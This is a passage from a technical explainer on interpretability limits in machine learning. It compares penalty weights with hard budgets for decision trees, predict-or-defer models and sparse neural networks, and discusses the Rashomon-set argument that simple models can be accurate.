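These results favour the weight for recovering sparse signals from clean measurements, but they are weak evidence against a budget of five leaves or five features. The user chooses that whole number to suit a reader, so it has no true value from which it could be 3% off. Data on patients or borrowers are also usually noisy, and all three versions were much less sensitive in a noisy simulation with 10,000 coefficients, a quarter of them nonzero.

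### Choosing a weight or a budget

Analysts often choose a weight by *cross-validation*. They divide the data into, say, five parts, train on four at each candidate weight and measure the error on the fifth. They repeat this until every part has been used for testing, then pick the weight with the lowest average error. The scikit-learn developers similarly choose the weight for pruning by its score on validation data.

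This procedure selects the weight for accuracy, so if trees with 60 leaves predict best, it will favour a weight that produces about 60 leaves, even if nobody can read them. The error estimate for a weight can also combine trees of different sizes, because the same weight may give four leaves in one round and two in the next, as at the two hospitals. An analyst who cross-validates over budgets instead gets a separate error estimate for each size, and can show a reader how much accuracy a smaller tree would lose.

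A budget is easier to justify when the limit comes from outside the data. A scoring card may have room for only six questions, or a hospital rule may let a black-box model decide at most 20% of cases. Nobody then has to say how many errors a question must prevent to justify including it.

A weight is easier to justify when both sides of the trade-off have known costs. Schwartz and colleagues give the example of *learning to reject*, which Chow studied in 1970. In this problem, a classifier can decline to answer for a fixed penalty of less than half the penalty for an error. If a wrong decision costs a bank $100 and an expert's opinion costs $10, the weight is 0.1. The bank has no reason to fix in advance the share of cases it refers to the expert, since the best share depends on how many hard cases it gets.

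Leaves and features rarely have a cost of this kind. In a clinic with 200 patients a year, a weight of 0.01 makes each leaf equivalent to two errors a year. In a national programme with a million patients a year, the same weight makes each leaf equivalent to 10,000 errors, although the tree is no harder to read. A weight that seems reasonable for the clinic may therefore be far too high for the programme.

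Anyone setting a budget should also check the errors at the sizes just above and below it. In the five-tree example, a limit of three leaves gives 22 errors, a limit of four gives 12, and a limit of five gives 11, so four is a much better limit. If three was a rough guess about what readers can manage, these figures are a good reason to reconsider it.

### Whether a training budget holds on new data

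A limit on deferrals can be met in training but broken on new data, because the number of deferrals depends on the inputs, whereas a limit on leaves or features always holds because the model does not change. In Schwartz and colleagues' results, the trees for breast cancer recurrence and heart disease met the 25% minimum coverage in training but covered only 17.4% and 20.4% of held-out patients, respectively. A CART tree for heart disease met a 50% minimum in training and covered 48.1% of held-out patients.

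Chance can explain most of this, because the held-out sets had only about 86 and 54 patients. If a tree's true coverage is 25%, its coverage in a sample of 86 has a standard deviation of about 4.7 percentage points, so 17.4% is low but not extraordinary. Selection may also contribute, because an algorithm that picks from many trees tends to find some that meet the limit by luck.

A safety margin protects against both. Rudin and Carlson give a bound on how far a model's true error can exceed its training error, and it applies equally to the share of inputs deferred. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model f in a finite class F satisfies

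U(f) ≤ Uₙ(f) + √( (log |F| + log(1/δ)) / 2n )

where Uₙ(f) is the share deferred among n training cases and |F| is the number of models in the class. Take a tree with ten leaves whose splits the analyst fixed using other data. There are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, ways to choose which leaves defer. With 1,000 training cases and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.07. To be 95% sure of deferring no more than 30% of new inputs, the analyst should allow at most 23% in training. With 10,000 cases the margin shrinks to about 0.02.

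If the algorithm also chooses the splits from the same data, the class is far larger and the margin grows. Checking the finished tree on fresh cases is then usually better. Because there is only one model to check, 1,000 fresh cases give a margin of about 0.04, however large the class was. Both calculations assume that future inputs come from the same population as the sample, so a hospital that starts to admit a different mix of patients has to measure the coverage again.

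## How each form is solved

The penalised form tends to be easier to solve because the parts of a model do not have to share a fixed limit on total complexity. How much easier it is depends on the model.

### Which leaves should defer

Suppose that CART has already grown a tree with three leaves, and that each leaf may either predict or defer to a black box. On 100 training cases, they perform as follows:

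| Leaf | Cases | Tree's errors | Black box's errors | Errors saved by deferring | Errors saved per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 16 | 2 | 14 | 0.35 |
| B | 30 | 10 | 1 | 9 | 0.30 |
| C | 30 | 9 | 1 | 8 | 0.27 |

In the penalised form, a leaf defers its cases if doing so saves more than λ errors per case. At λ = 0.32 only A defers, and at λ = 0.28 both A and B do. Each leaf's decision takes one comparison and doesn't depend on the other leaves. As λ falls, the leaves defer in the order A, B, C, so the tree can defer only 0, 40, 70 or 100 cases.

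Deferring leaf A avoids the most errors per case, but with a budget of 60 cases, it leaves too few to defer B or C as well. Deferring B and C together uses exactly 60 cases and avoids 17 errors, compared with 14 for A. The constrained form therefore returns a tree with 18 errors, while the best penalised solution within the budget makes 21.

Schwartz and colleagues treat this as a *knapsack problem*, in which one picks the most valuable set of items that a bag can carry. The items are the leaves, the weight of an item is its number of cases, and its value is the number of errors saved. With L leaves there are 2ᴸ possible sets, but a program does not have to list them. Let S(j, u) be the most errors that the first j leaves can save with at most u deferrals. If leaf j has n_j cases and saves v_j errors, then

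S(j, u) = max{ S(j − 1, u), S(j − 1, u − n_j) + v_j }

where the second option requires n_j ≤ u. Filling in this table takes about L × n steps for n training cases. For 32 leaves and 10,000 cases, that is 320,000 steps, compared with more than four billion sets, and the last row gives the answer for every budget at once. Knapsack problems are NP-hard in general, but the difficult ones involve weights far larger than the number of cases in any dataset.

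### Searching all trees

Choosing the splits as well is much harder. Finding the best tree is an NP-complete problem, so no known algorithm solves every instance quickly, and CART settles for adding one split at a time. Chaouki, Read and Bifet (2024), in *Branches*, present an exact algorithm for the penalised form. It minimises the error rate plus a weight γ for each split. (Here λ remains the price of a deferral.)

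The algorithm works with *branches*, which are sets of conditions such as "over 60 and a smoker". The order of the conditions does not matter, so the algorithm has to evaluate a branch only once even if thousands of trees contain it. Let e(p) be the share of all training cases that branch p gets wrong if it ends in a leaf. The lowest total that any subtree below p can reach is

V(p) = min{ e(p), γ + min over features j of [ V(p and j) + V(p and not j) ] }

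The objective adds the contributions from the two sides of a split, so the best subtree on one side does not depend on the subtree chosen for the other.

With q yes/no features there are 3^q branches, because for each feature a branch can require a yes, require a no or ignore it. For 20 features that is about 3.5 billion, so the algorithm has to avoid most of them, which it does using what Chaouki and colleagues call the *Purification Bound*. Another split adds a penalty of at least γ and at best leaves no errors, so V(p) is at least the smaller of e(p) and γ. If e(p) is no larger than γ, no split can improve the objective and the algorithm closes the branch.

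Suppose the algorithm is comparing two first splits for a tree on 100 cases, and each split adds as much to the total as five errors. Each resulting branch adds either its own errors or, if it is split again, at least 5. Splitting on age gives branches with 4 and 12 errors, so the total is at least 5 + 4 + 5 = 14. Splitting on blood pressure gives branches with 15 and 20 errors, so the total is at least 5 + 5 + 5 = 15.

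The algorithm explores age first because its bound is lower. The best split of the 12-error branch leaves 3 errors and adds 8 to the total for age, bringing it to 17. A tree that starts with blood pressure could still have a lower total, so the algorithm searches that variable's 15-error branch next. If every split there leaves at least 5 errors, the branch adds at least 10 and the total is at least 20. The algorithm can then discard every tree that starts with blood pressure without splitting the 20-error branch.

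A higher weight γ lets the algorithm discard more branches. Chaouki and colleagues prove an upper limit on the number of evaluations. For 20 yes/no features and two labels, the limit is about 2.8 million at γ = 0.1. At γ = 0.01 it is about 46 billion, more than the total number of branches, so the limit doesn't guarantee any saving.

In the tests, each program had five minutes per dataset. On the first of the MONK problems, a set of small artificial benchmarks, Branches needed 146 iterations and GOSDT needed 83,928. Neither finished on the tic-tac-toe boards, but the best tree Branches had found classified 92.8% of the boards correctly, compared with 79.2% for GOSDT's. Dropping one redundant yes/no feature per square let Branches finish in 16 seconds. A program called STreeD was faster on the mushroom data, which it solved in 11 seconds. Branches found the same tree but could not prove within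 five minutes that it was the best.

A node can also split a feature with several values into several branches, which counts as a single split. On the mushroom data, a tree with one such split reached 98.5% accuracy, the same as the best tree with three yes/no splits. Whether it is simpler depends on Ω, because one such split can create many leaves.

### A cap on depth or size

A depth cap of D is easy to add to this recursion. A branch's depth is its number of conditions, so the program just stops splitting branches that have D conditions. The cap also reduces the search, leaving only 87,441 branches with 20 features and a maximum depth of 4. Depth-first programs such as DL8.5, MurTree and STreeD need a cap to avoid spending too long in one part of the search. In Branches the cap is optional, and Schwartz and colleagues warn that using it forfeits the guarantee of optimality.

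A cap on the number of leaves takes more bookkeeping, because the two sides of a split have to share it. Let V(p, k) be the lowest error below branch p with at most k leaves. Then V(p, 1) = e(p), and for larger k

V(p, k) = min{ e(p), min over j and i of [ V(p and j, i) + V(p and not j, k − i) ] }

where i runs from 1 to k − 1. For a cap of five leaves, the program has to compute ten sums for each feature at each branch instead of one. In return, it finds the best tree for every cap up to five, including trees that no weight selects. A budget on deferrals works in the same way, but the two sides then share up to n cases instead of a handful of leaves. The penalty saves the most computation here, because it removes the need to share anything.

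### Growing a tree that can defer

Schwartz and colleagues extended Branches to predict-or-defer trees by changing how a leaf's loss is calculated. In their version, PI-Branches, the loss is either the leaf's own errors or the black box's errors plus λ for each deferred case, whichever is less. Neither value can be negative, so the Purification Bound still holds.

They compared this exact search with two methods that need less computation. CART-and-convert grows an ordinary CART tree and then applies the per-leaf rule. PI-CART also adds one split at a time, but it accounts for the option to defer when scoring each split, so it favours splits that separate regions where the black box is informative from regions where it is not. The table gives held-out accuracy in percent, averaged over 15 datasets. The middle column averages over all levels of coverage, and the last uses the model with the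 best training accuracy among those that covered at least 75% of the training data.

| Method | All levels of coverage | At least 75% |
|---|---|---|
| PI-Branches | 85.39 | 84.13 |
| CART-and-convert, Gini impurity | 84.84 | 83.93 |
| CART-and-convert, entropy | 84.86 | 83.93 |
| PI-CART | 85.44 | 83.01 |

The averages in the middle column are within 0.60 points of one another, but some of the datasets could not have shown a difference between the methods. Every method scored 93.1% on the software-fault data and 93.9% on the thyroid disease data, the same as always predicting the more common label. The largest gap, 10.9 points, came from sonar data with only 63 held-out cases, and the small datasets did not consistently favour any method. On tic-tac-toe, CART-and-convert beat exact search by 95.1% to 91.4%. This can happen because exact search finds the lowest penalised total on the training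 data, which need not give the best held-out accuracy at each level of coverage.

Exact search also took about two hours per dataset on a computing cluster, and it ran out of memory on the two largest datasets, which the averages exclude.

Schwartz and colleagues also prove a limit on how much can be gained by choosing better splits. Let R* be the lowest risk of any tree in the class that never defers, and suppose CART finds a tree with this risk. If the black box is equally accurate everywhere, converting this tree gives a lower convex hull at most R*(1 − 2R*) above the hull for all predict-or-defer trees in the class. This bound is largest at R* = 1/4, where it is 12.5 percentage points, and is 8 points at R* = 0.1.

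Let z, the cost of deferring one case, be the black box's error rate plus λ. The converted tree could defer nothing or everything, so its penalised total is at most the smaller of R* and z. A leaf that predicts its most common label is wrong at most half the time, so deferring cannot cut its cost below 2z times its errors. The total for any tree is therefore at least 2z · R* when z is at most 1/2. The difference between these bounds is largest at z = R*, where it equals R* − 2R*².

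Real black boxes are more accurate in some regions than in others, which adds a term α to the bound. This term is the largest share of extra errors, beyond the black box's average rate, that any tree in the class can isolate in some of its leaves. If the black box has error rate r, α cannot exceed r(1 − r), so an error rate of 5% adds at most 4.75 points. Even without α, a bound of 8 or 12 points is too loose to explain average differences of 0.6 points. Much of the closeness must therefore be due to the particular datasets.

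The assumption about the black box matters. Schwartz and colleagues generated data on which the black box was always right for half of the inputs and guessed on the other half. One feature showed which half an input belonged to but carried no information about the label, so ordinary CART gained nothing from splitting on it. PI-CART and PI-Branches could split on it and defer to the black box only where it was reliable, and both clearly outperformed CART-and-convert.

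Adding one split at a time can also miss splits that help only in combination. Suppose the label is 1 exactly when x₁ = x₂, as in the seven-point example, but with equal numbers of points in all four combinations. A split on either feature leaves both labels equally common on both sides, so CART measures no gain, although two levels of splits would classify every point correctly. This weakness shows up in the MONK problems, which the researchers left out of the averages because such methods are known to fail on them. On the first problem, exact search scored 100% and CART-and-convert 94.1%. On the second, exact search scored 72.5%, PI-CART 70.6% and the two versions of CART-and-convert 51.6% and 54.3%. The third has a simpler rule, and all the methods scored above 99% on it.

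### Neural networks and adaptive weights

A neural network has too many parts to search through, so training adjusts its parameters in many small steps, each of which lowers the objective on a batch of examples. With a fixed penalty, the objective is the loss plus λ · Ω, with λ held constant throughout training. This requires an Ω that changes smoothly with the parameters, which a count does not. *Controlled Sparsity via Constrained Optimization* (Gallego-Posada, Ramirez and colleagues, 2022) therefore uses a technique that attaches a random on/off gate to each group of parameters. The expected share of open gates, called the *density*, does change smoothly.

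To meet a budget instead, a program can adjust the weight during training. This is a Lagrangian method, and the adjustable weight is its *multiplier*:

```
choose a budget t and two step sizes, a and b
start with λ = 0
repeat until training ends:
    measure the loss R and the interpretability loss Ω
    λ ← max(0, λ + b · (Ω − t))
    parameters ← parameters − a · gradient of (R + λ · Ω)
```

If the budget is a density of 0.3, the current density is 0.8 and b is 0.1, the multiplier λ rises by 0.05 in this step. It keeps rising while the density exceeds 0.3 and falls once the density drops below 0.3. If b is zero, λ never changes and the method is equivalent to using a fixed penalty.

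By the time the network's density falls to the target, the multiplier may have grown so large that it pushes the density well below the target, which lowers accuracy. Gallego-Posada and colleagues therefore reset the multiplier to zero whenever the density is at or below the target.

On a small image-recognition network with a fixed penalty, the density stayed above 80% while λ grew by several orders of magnitude, then suddenly dropped below 40%. With the adaptive multiplier, the density ended close to each target. A larger network, ResNet50, was then trained on ImageNet photographs with a separate limit for each of 48 layers. For comparison, the filters with the smallest weights were removed from an already trained network, which was then retrained for 20 passes through the data. The full network had an error of 23.90%.

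| Target density | Density reached | Error with adaptive multipliers | Error after removal and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90.58% | 24.97% | 24.68% |
| 70% | 70.36% | 26.98% | 26.14% |
| 50% | 50.70% | 27.89% | 29.16% |
| 30% | 31.44% | 31.71% | 34.74% |

The adaptive multipliers gave lower errors only at the two stricter targets. All four networks ended slightly over the limit, so a user who cannot accept any excess would need to set a slightly lower target. The experiment shows that the method controls Ω well, but not that it makes a network readable, since ResNet50 still had over seven million parameters at the 30% target.

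### The case against fixed penalties

In *Position*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue that deep learning should not rely on fixed penalties for non-negotiable requirements.

Their first reason is that, as with tree D, there may be no weight that gives the constrained solution. In their example, a single parameter x runs from 0 to π/2, and the aim is to minimise cos x while keeping sin x at or below 0.6. The lowest cos x within that limit is 0.8. The penalised form never returns this solution, because its minimum is at x = π/2 when λ is below 1 and at x = 0 when λ is above 1. The simple adaptive method above also fails, since the penalised objective is still lowest at one of these two ends for any given λ. Ramirez and colleagues reach the right answer only with a damped update, which responds to the current violation as well as the accumulated violation, but damping adds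 another setting to tune.

Searching for a weight also takes a lot of computation, because every attempt is a full training run. Ramirez and colleagues needed seven runs to bring a network's density within one point of 50%, whereas an adaptive multiplier can do this in one. In another task, the average predicted probability of one class had to be at least 70%. None of 20 weights hit this target, but 15 of 20 step sizes for the multiplier did. The adaptive method reached an accuracy of 84%, compared with 74% for the closest weight. Adjusting the multiplier lengthened a run by only 2% to 5%. Ramirez and colleagues concede that a finer search might well have found a suitable weight. The adaptive method also saves less computation for a user who wants to see the whole frontier before choosing, since that takes many runs in either form.

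The remaining reason concerns accountability. Lowering a penalty weight has the same effect as relaxing a stated limit, but it is less visible because it can pass for routine tuning. An organisation can avoid this risk by publishing a limit and checking the finished model against it, whichever form it used in training.

Ramirez and colleagues restrict their argument to firm requirements. They accept penalties for preferences and for proxies without a clear threshold, and many interpretability losses are such proxies. A conditional entropy of 0.5 bits, for example, rarely corresponds to anything a user has asked for.

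### Duality gaps in rich classes

For large networks, the duality gap may be smaller than these examples suggest. Chamon and Ribeiro (2020), in *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning*, study problems in which the constrained quantity is itself an expected loss. They show that solving the dual problem gives a nearly optimal result if the class of models is rich enough and the constraints are not too hard to satisfy. *The empirical duality gap of constrained statistical learning* (2020) puts this into a formula. With high probability, the difference between the dual value computed from N examples and the true constrained optimum is at most

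(1 + ‖λ‖) · L · ε + V

Here ε measures how far the class falls short of approximating every function in a much larger class, L is a constant that depends on the losses, and ‖λ‖ is the sum of the best multipliers. The last term, V, comes from sampling and shrinks roughly as √(log N / N). If L is 1, ε is 0.01 and the multiplier is 4, the first term is 0.05. With a stricter budget and a multiplier of 20, the first term is 0.21.

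These results assume convex losses. Chamon, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses*, extend them to classification with non-convex losses, provided that no single input has a positive probability and that the larger class lets a function copy one model on some inputs and another model elsewhere. This has the same effect as the random choice between two models described earlier. If the inputs vary continuously, they can be split between the two models in any proportion, so the combined model can reach any point on the line between the two originals. The frontier therefore has none of the bulges where the penalised form would miss points.

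Interpretable classes are deliberately small, so ε is large and the guarantee is weak. A tree with one split cannot match one tree on half the inputs and a different tree on the rest. A deeper tree comes closer, which is consistent with the finding that the penalised form lost less accuracy as trees grew deeper. The theory also excludes limits on the parameters themselves, such as a budget on leaves or nonzero coefficients. It can handle a budget on uncoverage, which is an expected loss.

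The returned model can exceed the budget even when the gap in value is small. *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems* (2024) shows that the guarantee on violations also improves as the class becomes richer, but weakens when the constraints are strict or the problem is very sensitive to small changes.

### Building the limit into the model

Sometimes a designer can avoid both the weight and the budget by choosing a class in which every model meets the requirement. Ramirez and colleagues recommend this wherever the structure of the problem allows it. *The Standard Interpretable Model* applies the idea to neural networks that work with *concepts*, properties a user can name, such as "round". One of its requirements is that a prediction may change only if a concept changes.

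A penalty cannot guarantee this property, because training measures violations only on the training examples. Suppose that a network scores pictures of apples by the formula

score = roundness + max(0, brightness − 1)

and that no training picture has a brightness above 1. Brightness then has no effect on any training score, so the penalty is zero. Raising λ changes nothing, and neither does an adaptive multiplier, because there is no violation to correct. In a brighter picture, however, the score depends on brightness as well as roundness. If the designer instead builds the network so that its final stage receives only the roundness value, brightness cannot affect the score in any other way, in any picture. The controlled experiments in *The Standard Interpretable Model* agree with this reasoning. Properties that the researchers enforced through the loss held only approximately and only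 for data like the training data, while properties built into the architecture held for all inputs.

The guarantee covers only what the designer builds in. If the network's roundness value responds to brightness, the score will too, even though the score is computed from that value alone. Restricting the final stage to concepts can also reduce accuracy, because the concepts contain at most as much information about the label as the full input, and often less.

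*The Standard Interpretable Model* recovers the missing information by adding an unrestricted component, called a *residual*, to the concept-based score. The residual learns to correct that score but cannot influence how the concept-based part learns. A user can therefore switch the residual off and get exactly the interpretable model that separate training would have produced, but with the residual on, the prediction can again depend on information outside the concepts. A predict-or-defer tree keeps the two sources separate, so a reader can tell which predictions came from the interpretable model alone.

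## Why a limit on interpretability can raise or lower test error

A limit on interpretability removes models from the class that an algorithm searches, so the best model left is never better than the best model in the full class. Test error can still fall because, with limited data, an algorithm rarely finds the best model in a large class and may come closer to the best one in a small class.

### Approximation error and estimation error

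Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy, in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, divide the risk of a learned model into two parts. Let f̂ be the model in a class F with the lowest empirical risk, and let R*(F) be the lowest risk of any model in F. Then

R(f̂) = R*(F) + [ R(f̂) − R*(F) ]

The *approximation error*, R*(F), is the risk that would remain with unlimited data. The *estimation error*, in brackets, is the extra risk that comes from using a finite sample to choose a model.

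Suppose that only some models in F count as interpretable. Restricting the search to them can never reduce the approximation error, because each of them was already in F. It may reduce the estimation error. Let g be the largest gap between risk and empirical risk for any model in the class, and let f* be the model with the lowest risk. Then

R(f̂) ≤ Rₙ(f̂) + g ≤ Rₙ(f*) + g ≤ R(f*) + 2g

The middle step holds because no model has a lower empirical risk than f̂. The estimation error is therefore at most 2g. Shrinking the class cannot increase g.

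How large g can be depends on the sample size and on the *VC dimension*, a measure of how flexible a class is. A class *shatters* a set of inputs if, for every way of labelling them yes or no, some model in the class gives exactly those labels. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. For trees that split only on age and have at most K leaves, it is exactly K. Such trees can give K different ages any labels, but K + 1 ages with alternating labels need K + 1 leaves. With n training cases and a VC dimension of d, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that g is at most a constant times

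√( (d + log(1/δ)) / n )

The bound holds for every possible population. On an easy population, even a very flexible class may have little estimation error for a limit to remove.

### How the sample size decides

Suppose the best model in the full class has a risk of 0.10 and the best interpretable model has a risk of 0.12. Suppose also the estimation error is 1/√n without the limit and 0.2/√n with it. The bound suggests a fivefold difference like this when the full class has about 25 times the VC dimension of the interpretable one.

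| Training cases | Risk without the limit | Risk with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15 | 0.12 + 0.01 = 0.13 |
| 1,600 | 0.10 + 0.025 = 0.125 | 0.12 + 0.005 = 0.125 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.10 + 0.001 = 0.101 | 0.12 + 0.0002 = 0.1202 |

The interpretability limit lowers test error by 0.02 with 400 cases but raises it by about 0.02 with a million. A hospital with the smaller dataset and a national health service with the larger one could therefore correctly reach opposite conclusions about the same two model classes.

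The benefit at 400 cases does not require a size limit, because an analyst who let cross-validation choose the size of the tree would probably also end up with a small one. A clear drop in test error under a limit is therefore a sign that the unrestricted algorithm overfitted.

The analysis assumes that nobody uses the training data to decide which models count as interpretable. An analyst who looks at the fitted trees and then classifies the most accurate one as interpretable has in effect searched a larger class, so the smaller estimation error no longer applies.

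Dziugaite and colleagues add the caveat that if the best model in a class makes almost no errors, the estimation error can shrink in proportion to d/n, which is much faster than √(d/n). A limit that excludes the near-perfect models can lose this advantage. For example, suppose the full class has a VC dimension of 100 and the interpretable class has one of 10. With 10,000 cases, and ignoring constants, the fast rate gives the full class an estimation error of 100/10,000, or 0.01, and the slow rate gives the interpretable class √(10/10,000), or about 0.03. The interpretable class then has both higher approximation error and higher estimation error. Below about 1,000 cases, its estimation error would be lower than that of the full class.

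### A readable formula that is hard to find

A limit can also make the best remaining model harder to compute. Dziugaite and colleagues illustrate this with *3-term DNF formulas*, which join three lists of conditions with "or", such as "(fever and cough) or over 80 or pregnant". Suppose one such formula classifies every case correctly, so the approximation error is zero with or without the limit.

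Unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists think is false, no algorithm can reliably learn an accurate 3-term formula in a time that grows only polynomially with the number of features. The task becomes feasible if the answer may take another form. Every 3-term formula is equivalent to a list of three-way alternatives that must all hold. The example becomes

(fever or over 80 or pregnant) and (cough or over 80 or pregnant)

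With n yes/no features there are 2n possible conditions, counting negations, and so (2n)³ triples. An algorithm can start with all these triples and delete every one that is false for some positive training case. The remaining triples form a rule that fits the data. For 20 features it starts with 64,000 triples, which a computer can handle easily, but the final list may be far too long for a person to read. This method also needs more training data, because the number of cases needed for the guarantee grows with n³ instead of n.

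The result concerns the worst case as the number of features grows, so a search for a short formula over ten features may still succeed. But if an algorithm finds no accurate short formula, the class may contain one that the search missed.

### The argument from many good models

The decomposition allows any outcome. Some researchers argue that for a large group of problems, the rise in approximation error is usually small. Their argument has three premises:

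1. The outcomes are noisy, so cases with the same features can have different labels.
2. Noise makes many models nearly as good as the best one.
3. Where there are many nearly optimal models, at least one of them is simple.

The statistician Leo Breiman called the abundance of good models the *Rashomon effect*, after a 1950 film in which four characters give conflicting accounts of the same crimes. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the *Rashomon set* as all models whose empirical risk is within a tolerance θ of the lowest:

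{ f ∈ F : Rₙ(f) ≤ Rₙ(f̂) + θ }

The *Rashomon ratio* is the share of the class that belongs to this set. If the risks of the five invented trees were empirical risks, a tolerance of 0.05 would include only tree E, which has 12 leaves. A tolerance of 0.10 would also include D and B, and the simplest member would be B, with four leaves. Looking for the simplest member reverses the roles in the constrained form, since it minimises the interpretability loss within a limit on risk.

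Some researchers apply the tolerance to the penalised objective instead. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) uses this definition and gives 1–3% as a typical tolerance. The choice of definition can change which trees are in the set. With a weight of 0.01 per leaf, the penalised objective is 0.26 for B and 0.24 for E, so a tolerance of 0.02 admits B even though it makes ten more errors per hundred cases. A simple tree's membership in the Rashomon set is therefore evidence of accuracy only if the tolerance applies to the errors alone.

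### Do many good models include a simple one?

If simple models were scattered at random through the full class, a high Rashomon ratio would make it likely that at least one of them is nearly optimal. Semenova, Rudin and Parr calculate that if 1% of 100,000 models are nearly optimal, their accuracy guarantee holds with at least 99% probability for a random selection of 526 models. If only 0.1% are, the selection must contain 5,156 models for the same probability. They describe random selection as artificial, since nobody chooses an interpretable class that way.

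Their measurements show that this version of the argument helps little in practice. For 38 public datasets, they estimated the Rashomon ratio of decision trees of depth seven, using a tolerance of five percentage points. The ratios they call large are around 10⁻³⁷ or 10⁻³⁸ percent. These ratios are so small largely because the class is so big. A full tree of depth seven has 128 leaves, which allow 2¹²⁸ labellings for each choice of splits. If exactly one labelling were good for every choice of splits, the ratio would be 3 × 10⁻³⁷ percent. At such ratios, a random selection would need more than 10³⁹ models to be likely to include a good one, but with 20 yes/no features there are at most 128,000 trees of depth two.

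The argument therefore depends on how close simple models are to complicated ones. Rudin and colleagues suppose that the set of good models contains a ball, meaning a good model and every model within some distance of it. If every complicated model has a simple one within that distance, the ball must contain a simple model. For example, a ball of good high-degree polynomials may include a polynomial of lower degree.

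Semenova, Rudin and Parr prove a version for losses that change little between similar models. If every model in the Rashomon set has a close enough simple neighbour, the set contains many simple models, and a larger set contains more of them. However, these conditions guarantee at least one accurate simple model whatever the set's size. For example, if the most accurate model has a simple neighbour that disagrees with it on 2% of training cases, that neighbour's training error is at most two percentage points higher. The result therefore depends mostly on the assumption that simple models come close to complicated ones. A larger Rashomon set makes accurate simple models more numerous and easier to find.

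The assumption can fail even when the labels are noisy. Suppose there are ten yes/no features, all combinations are equally common, and the label is 1 when an odd number of features are "yes", but 20% of the labels are then flipped at random. A tree that checks all ten features on every path has 1,024 leaves and a risk of 0.20. A leaf that skips even one feature is wrong half the time, so a tree needs more than 850 leaves to stay within five percentage points of the best risk. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) acknowledges that cases with extremely small Rashomon sets are easy to construct, but reports that most real tabular datasets seem to have large ones.

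The experiments on the 38 datasets give limited support to the link between large Rashomon sets and good simple models. Semenova, Rudin and Parr trained logistic regression, CART, random forests, boosted trees and support vector machines. Wherever the Rashomon ratio was large, the five methods' training accuracies were within about five points of one another, and test accuracy was within about five points of training accuracy. The methods sometimes also performed alike where the ratio was small, so similar performance does not show that the ratio is large.

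Rudin and colleagues turn this into a rule of thumb that is easy to apply: if several standard algorithms perform alike, it is worth searching for a simpler model. But five points is a wide margin when the disputed difference is often only two or three. The simple models in these experiments were also logistic regression and pruned trees, with no limit of five leaves or five features.

### Does noise produce many good models?

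If a model is wrong on a share e of the original labels and someone flips each label with probability ρ, its new error rate is

ρ + (1 − 2ρ) · e

The factor 1 − 2ρ shrinks every difference in risk between models. When ρ is 0.25, the risk of tree E rises from 0.12 to 0.31 and that of tree B from 0.22 to 0.36. The gap falls from ten points to five, so B now meets a tolerance of 0.05. Whether B is actually closer to E in accuracy depends on the source of the noise. If the flips are clerical mistakes, B still makes ten more errors per hundred than E when both are checked against the correct labels. If the outcome itself is partly chance, as with whether a patient has a stroke next year, the true difference is five points.

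Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, also consider how analysts respond to noise. Noise increases the variance of the loss, which tends to widen the gap between training and test error. An analyst who sees this gap in cross-validation moves to a simpler class, where a larger share of models is nearly optimal.

They tested these steps separately. On four datasets, the tree depth that cross-validation selected for CART fell as they added label noise. Across 19 datasets, the Rashomon ratio fell as the models became more complex, both for trees of depth one to seven and for linear models with one to four features. They also flipped up to 25% of the labels in 12 datasets, with 25 random draws at each noise level, and listed all the nearly optimal sparse trees of depth four. On average, the number of these trees rose with the noise, and their predictions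 became more varied on most of the datasets, though not on two that were probably very noisy to begin with.

The higher ratio in simpler classes does not by itself show that those classes contain accurate models, because the tolerance is relative to the best model in the same class. If half the labels are "yes", the two trees without splits are each wrong half the time, so their class has a Rashomon ratio of 100% but no useful model. The evidence that simpler models predict well comes from the cross-validation step. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that the connection between noise and large Rashomon sets rests mostly on experiments rather than tight bounds.

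In linear regression, adding independent noise with variance v to a feature is equivalent to adding a ridge penalty with weight v, because it increases the expected squared error of the prediction wx by v · w². In the example of the child's age, noise with a variance of 0.27 in the height measurements would lower the best coefficient from 1.27 to 1. Semenova and colleagues prove that the Rashomon ratio for ridge regression rises with this kind of noise. But ridge regression removes no features, so it doesn't make the model shorter.

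*Using Noise to Infer Aspects of Simplicity Without Learning* (Boner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies how much simplification to expect at a given noise level. As motivation, it lists eight datasets on reoffending and credit for which decision trees with four to ten leaves are as accurate as black-box models.

Label noise can reduce the accuracy of simpler models more than that of flexible ones. *Optimal hypersurface decision trees* (2025) compares ordinary trees with more flexible ones whose splits can be curved surfaces. Up to 20% label noise, all the methods lost similar amounts of accuracy on new data. When noise rose from 20% to 25%, three simpler methods lost another 1.47% to 1.73%, while the flexible trees lost 0.91%. The flexible trees fitted the noisy training labels better than the true rule did, yet performed well on new data. The differences are small, but they go against the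 expectation that more noise should hurt flexible models most.

Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, draws the strongest conclusion from this work, that a large Rashomon effect and a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity generally do not occur together. The claim explicitly requires enough noise and a simple class that approximates the complex one well. Rudin excludes problems such as recognising a chair in a photograph, where the input determines the label.

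The claim also depends on a broad definition of "simple", which covers any model that fits on an index card or a sheet of paper, including optimised trees and *generalised additive models*, which add up a separate curve for each feature. Rudin cites Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac. Hoadley found that all models with 27 to 36 characteristics performed equally well, and that a large scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 connection weights. This is good evidence that the neural network was unnecessary, but it does not show that a limit of five features would not have reduced accuracy.

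### When a small tree can approximate a black box

The assumption that simple models come close to complex ones has a theory of its own. Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, ask how deep a tree must be to copy a given yes/no classifier, whatever the population of inputs. They prove that if the permitted splits have a finite VC dimension, exactly one of three things is true:

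- Trees with these splits cannot copy the classifier to every desired accuracy.
- They can, but no formula based on the accuracy alone limits the depth they need.
- A single fixed depth is enough for every population and every accuracy.

The theorem rules out intermediate cases, such as a depth that grows slowly as the permitted error shrinks.

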